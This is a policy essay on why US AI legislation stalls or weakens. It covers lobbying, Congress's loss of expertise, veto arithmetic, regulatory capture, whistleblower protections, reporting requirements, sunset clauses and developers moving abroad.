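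Lobbying was only part of the reason Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law. Some consumer advocates had also criticized the original law, and a working group convened by the governor recommended the new approach. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a likely response to pressure from both industry and the federal government. The elected legislators who voted for the weaker law may have had good reasons.

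Even so, the opponents had many chances to win, through amendments, a delay, a court order or a new law. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that in October business groups were asking the attorney general to reconsider the detailed rules. The law's supporters had to defend it each time, usually with far less money.

### What Congress knows

Members of Congress have to write AI laws with fewer experts than their predecessors had. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs were about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at Congress's own research agencies had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. A 2024 Supreme Court decision made the shortage worse by ending courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so Congress has to settle more of the details itself.

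Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company briefings, which favor the companies' interests, often take the place of independent advice. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, although Meta and Google also lobbied on many issues besides AI.

For *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) interviewed industry leaders, members of Congress and their staff, and analyzed 150 AI bills from the Congress of 2023 and 2024. None became law, while states passed more than 100 AI laws in the same two years. One Senate interviewee described a lot of fact-gathering on matters that other institutions had already studied.

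Most bills on any subject fail, so lawmakers' ignorance about AI is not the only reason AI bills fail. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin examined 150 AI bills introduced between 2017 and August 2025. Three passed, none of them about AI safety, and 89 stalled in committee. A committee chair can end a bill by never scheduling a vote, and better advice to lawmakers would not overcome a chair's opposition.

Congress got technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in the 1990s. The office produced some 750 reports in 23 years, under a board split evenly between the parties. It cost about $45 million a year in today's money, slightly less than the four companies spent on lobbying in 2025. A modern version might cost $100 million. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI for its parliament six months after ChatGPT appeared.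 This is good evidence that such an office can inform legislators quickly, but not that they will act on what they learn.

### The votes in the new Congress

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). Wiblin puts their House majority at 250 seats or more. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority prevent a final vote. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

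| | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, ordinary bill | 218 | 250 | 0 |
| Senate, to end a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 250 | 40 |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems possible, since several, including Josh Hawley, already support AI rules. Overriding a veto would be much harder because it would require votes from a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and more than a fifth of the House's. Members' views on AI now largely follow party lines, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Democrats also disagree on some points, and in early December lawmakers had not settled which proposals to include in a final bill or whether it should displace state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia,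 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Opponents of regulation can stop a bill with 41 senators, or with the president and 34 senators. Because they do not need a majority, access to a few dozen reliable members may be worth more to them than a victory in a close race. This helps explain why a group might spend money on candidates who are likely to win anyway.

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" but said he would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Democrats could attach AI measures to bills he cannot easily veto, such as the annual defense bill. Congress's only AI provisions of 2023 and 2024 passed this way, in a defense bill, though they mostly concerned training and military projects and put no limits on developers. Wiblin suggests funding CAISI the same way.

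### Regulators that depend on the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. It seldom requires bribery, because an agency that relies on companies for information, test methods and future jobs for its staff may gradually adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable.

Carvão and colleagues found that many people considered the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, underfunded for its task. Their industry interviewees also thought that regulators lacked expertise. Large companies led the policy discussions, while start-up executives said their firms lacked the resources to contribute much. An agency that consults industry may therefore hear mostly from a few large firms.

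The usual remedy is to give governments the staff and computers to test models without a company's help. A safety employee at a frontier developer told Carvão and colleagues that government laboratories could help with some tests for catastrophic risks that the company probably could not legally run alone. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from normal civil service pay limits to attract specialists. But skilled staff also need a legal right to see the models, because a company can otherwise refuse to share them, as Anthropic reportedly did when the institute sought access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

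### Whether companies' proposals serve the companies

Critics of the industry often assume that any rule a company proposes must benefit the company, and some cases fit this well. xAI went to court against Colorado's law, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against the author of New York's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, which would free it from stricter state laws. Most of the industry interviewees in *Governance at a Crossroads* wanted the government to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology, which would shift much of the responsibility from developers to their customers.

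Anthropic supports stricter regulation, including the California and New York laws, and recommends a compute threshold that its co-founder expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies. A company that wanted only weak rules would not do this. But strict rules could still help Anthropic if it already meets them and its rivals do not, or if customers pay more for products from a company known for safety.

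Self-interest more easily explains Anthropic's draft federal bill. The bill's rule that only a judge may halt a model came just months after the Commerce Department's June order against the company, though the rule might also be good policy.

AI companies sometimes propose strict rules. If legislators assume that every such rule hides an advantage for the company, no evidence could prove them wrong. They would learn more by checking each provision separately, asking whether it would constrain the company that proposed it, who would define its main terms, and whether the company could avoid it by keeping a model for internal use.

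### Secrecy about internal models

Regulators cannot question a company about dangers they don't know about. Wiblin wants Congress to make developers state under oath which models they are training, how much computation they are using and which safety tests went badly. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, so divided government is less of an obstacle to this than to new laws.

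Legislative committees need to know what to ask for. Employees can tell them, but many have good reason to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the shares of former staff who criticized the company, although OpenAI said it had never done so. California's SB 53 makes it illegal to punish whistleblowers for reporting a danger, but it mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming in another department might not be protected.

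There is good evidence from other industries that employees find problems official overseers miss. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of any money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent.

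Unlike fraud, a dangerous training run may be legal, so a law that protects only people who report crimes would not cover many of the most important warnings about AI. Congress could extend protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a model poses a serious danger to the public. Wiblin sees signs that such protections could win enough votes to survive a veto.

Congress could also require developers to report serious incidents directly to its committees. If reports go only to the Commerce Department, a president who opposes regulation can ignore them, and the other party may never find out. As a precedent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells Congress each year about serious safety events at the sites it regulates.

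Reporting requirements work only if someone can interpret the reports. After defective Firestone tires caused deadly crashes, Congress made car manufacturers report deaths and injuries to a federal database. Even with this data, regulators failed for years to recognize a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which the company's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. Reports about AI would be at least as technical, so legislative committees would need their own experts to read them.

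### Laws that take longer than models

A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea usually takes two to five years to mature in Congress. By then, a developer may have built several new generations of models. In Colorado, the replacement for the state's first AI law will take effect more than two and a half years after the original passed.

Khan and colleagues recommend sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators might accept an imperfect rule sooner if they knew it was temporary, and the deadline would force them to review it. The idea is plausible, but their study of stalled bills does not test it.

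A law with an expiry date can lapse despite broad support, as happened with the federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorist attack. It lapsed in July 2023 after a single senator blocked its renewal, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. An AI law with an expiry date would face the same danger, and a president could also veto its renewal, so the companies it restricted would only have to wait for it to lapse.

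Congress could keep the whole law from expiring by letting only the technical details expire. A duty to test frontier models could be permanent, while the compute threshold that defines them would expire every two years. If legislators missed the deadline, the regulator could set a temporary threshold until they acted.

### Work that can move abroad

Developers can respond to strict rules by leaving or threatening to leave. They have already withheld products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because it found the regulations there too unpredictable. Moving development is harder because a frontier developer needs thousands of scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and specialists who may not want to emigrate.

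A US law that applied only to computers on American soil would be easy to avoid, because staff in California can control a training run in a rented data center on another continent. Moving the company is harder, so Congress could instead regulate any company that is based in the United States or sells there, wherever it trains its models. That would cover most of today's leading developers, but reaching a Chinese company with no American customers would require an agreement with China.
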